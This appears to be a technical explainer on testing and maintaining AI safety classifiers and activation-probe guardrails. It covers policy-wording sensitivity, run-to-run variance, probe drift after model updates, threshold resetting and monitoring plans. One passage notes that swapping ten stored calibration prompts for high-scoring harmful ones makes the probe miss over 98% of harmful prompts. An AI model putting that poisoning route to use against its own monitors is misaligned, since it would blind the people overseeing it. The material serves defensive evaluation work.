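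The policy text can limit a classifier's score more than the readers do. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can build AI agents, checks for this by giving a judge model the policy's rules, a case and its label, and asking whether the label follows from the rules. The check is then repeated without the rules that support the label and, as a control, without the same number of randomly chosen rules. If the label depends on the policy, it should stop following when the supporting rules are removed but still follow when random ones are. In the compliance tasks, the policy's definitions were narrower than those used for the labels, so even a perfect reader of the policy would have lost points. Seeing the label can bias the judge toward accepting it, so people should review the failures and some of the passes.

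The service's reviewers could cause the same mismatch if they label by what they know the service wants. They should label by the policy text that the guard receives, and note every case where they disagree with the resulting label.

### Rewording the policy and repeating the run

A classifier's score under one wording of the policy depends partly on the luck of that wording. To measure how much, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested models on rewrites that three annotators agreed kept the policy's meaning. Models can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the researchers ran the same prompt three times and subtracted that rate of disagreement.

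| Judge | Identical reruns disagree | Extra changes when exceptions move | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

For three of the four small models, the most damaging rewrite moved exceptions from the rules they modify to a section at the front. Gemini was more sensitive to changes in sentence structure, which altered an extra 10.4% of verdicts. The larger GPT-5.6-sol was considerably inconsistent, but wording had no effect beyond that inconsistency. None of these models is a dedicated guard, but the service has reason to test its classifier for the same weakness because its policy depends on exceptions.

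The deployer can write three equivalent versions of its policy, with the exceptions in different places, and run each on the test set alongside repeated runs of the original. The spread in scores between versions shows how far to trust the classifier's score. Chakrabarti and colleagues' Binocular Labeling uses a similar comparison to improve a policy. If F1 ranges from 0.78 to 0.84 across versions, the deployer shouldn't switch to a rival classifier just because it scores 0.83.

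Rewording the messages is also a useful check. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) replaced a chatbot's refusal with other refusals and scored them with Llama Guard 3. The average safety scores stayed between 0.96 and 0.99, but for some prompts a new phrasing changed the score by more than 0.9, enough to reverse the verdict.

Training also adds chance, because two random seeds can produce different classifiers from the same labels. The seed determines choices such as which examples the developer holds out. There is less published evidence on this than on wording. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained five versions of each probe. After one fine-tuning run, the probes' AUROC had fallen by an average of 0.047, just inside a common limit of 0.05, but one of the five had fallen by 0.055. A team with only that probe would have concluded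 that the drop exceeded the limit. Training a probe five times takes very little compute, so the service can report the range. Repeating a full fine-tuning run takes a lot of compute, but a difference of a few points between two single runs doesn't show which method is better.

### When the model beneath a probe changes

A probe reads another model's activations, so updating that model can break the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones repaired every damaged probe Duan targeted, and it needs no labels.

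However, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In November 2026, Shire and Kim tested how a fixed probe and threshold perform when the model changes. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts each and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version, making 18 comparisons across 16 updates. They used some harmless prompts to set the threshold and others to measure the false-positive rate, and redrew this split 1,000 times.

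The ranking barely changed, with no AUROC moving by more than 0.0058. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case, replacing the base Mistral 7B with an instruction-tuned version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 9,700 safe messages a day would then get about 1,470 false alarms instead of 98. In another comparison, between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged too few messages, and its recall fell from 74% to 37%.

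These results are compatible because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more messages over a fixed threshold. If harmless messages' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising the average by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate to 15%. The actual updates often changed the spread of scores as well. In 63 further tests, Shire and Kim could account for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases using both the average and the spread, and in 73% using the average alone.

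The successful repair ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. It needed no new labels, and in the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Duan's repair was less suitable for restoring the rate. One version of the map left it off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13.

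Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old recall. After the worst update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the restored rate, down from 40%. The stored prompts also need protection. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored especially high, the probe missed more than 98% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

Most of the damage appeared in the first phase, which mainly replaced base models with instruction-tuned ones and gave both raw text without a chat format. A deployer would rarely make that change. In the second phase, which covered later releases and further training of chat models, the false-positive rate doubled or halved in three of nine comparisons. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Still, a one-in-three chance of a badly placed threshold justifies a check that requires one pass over 1,000 stored messages.

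### What to repeat after each change

The service has to define "harmless" by the new policy. If its stored messages were collected under the old definition, they contain no dosage questions, and a threshold set on them could block many of the questions the new policy allows.

| What changed | What to repeat | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| The guard, or the model beneath a probe | Rescore the stored safe messages, reset the threshold, rerun the disputed items and undisputed harms | None |
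| The policy | Relabel stored items that the new wording affects, and collect newly disputed items | About 100 for each type of message whose label changes |
| The traffic | Label a new random sample | About 300 |

Some changes arrive without notice, particularly if another company hosts the model. A change in the share of messages that the guard flags gives an early warning. With 10,000 messages a day and a usual share of 5%, chance moves the daily figure by about 0.2 points, so a rise to 6% needs an explanation. The service can then rescore its stored messages. If their scores have changed, the model or its setup has changed; otherwise, the traffic has probably changed.

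The flagged share can't reveal a new kind of false cure that the guard never flags, so the service also needs to keep labelling random messages. At 300 a month, it would collect about 108 violations in a year. If the guard caught 96 of them, the interval for recall would be 82% to 94%, provided the model, policy and traffic had stayed much the same all year.
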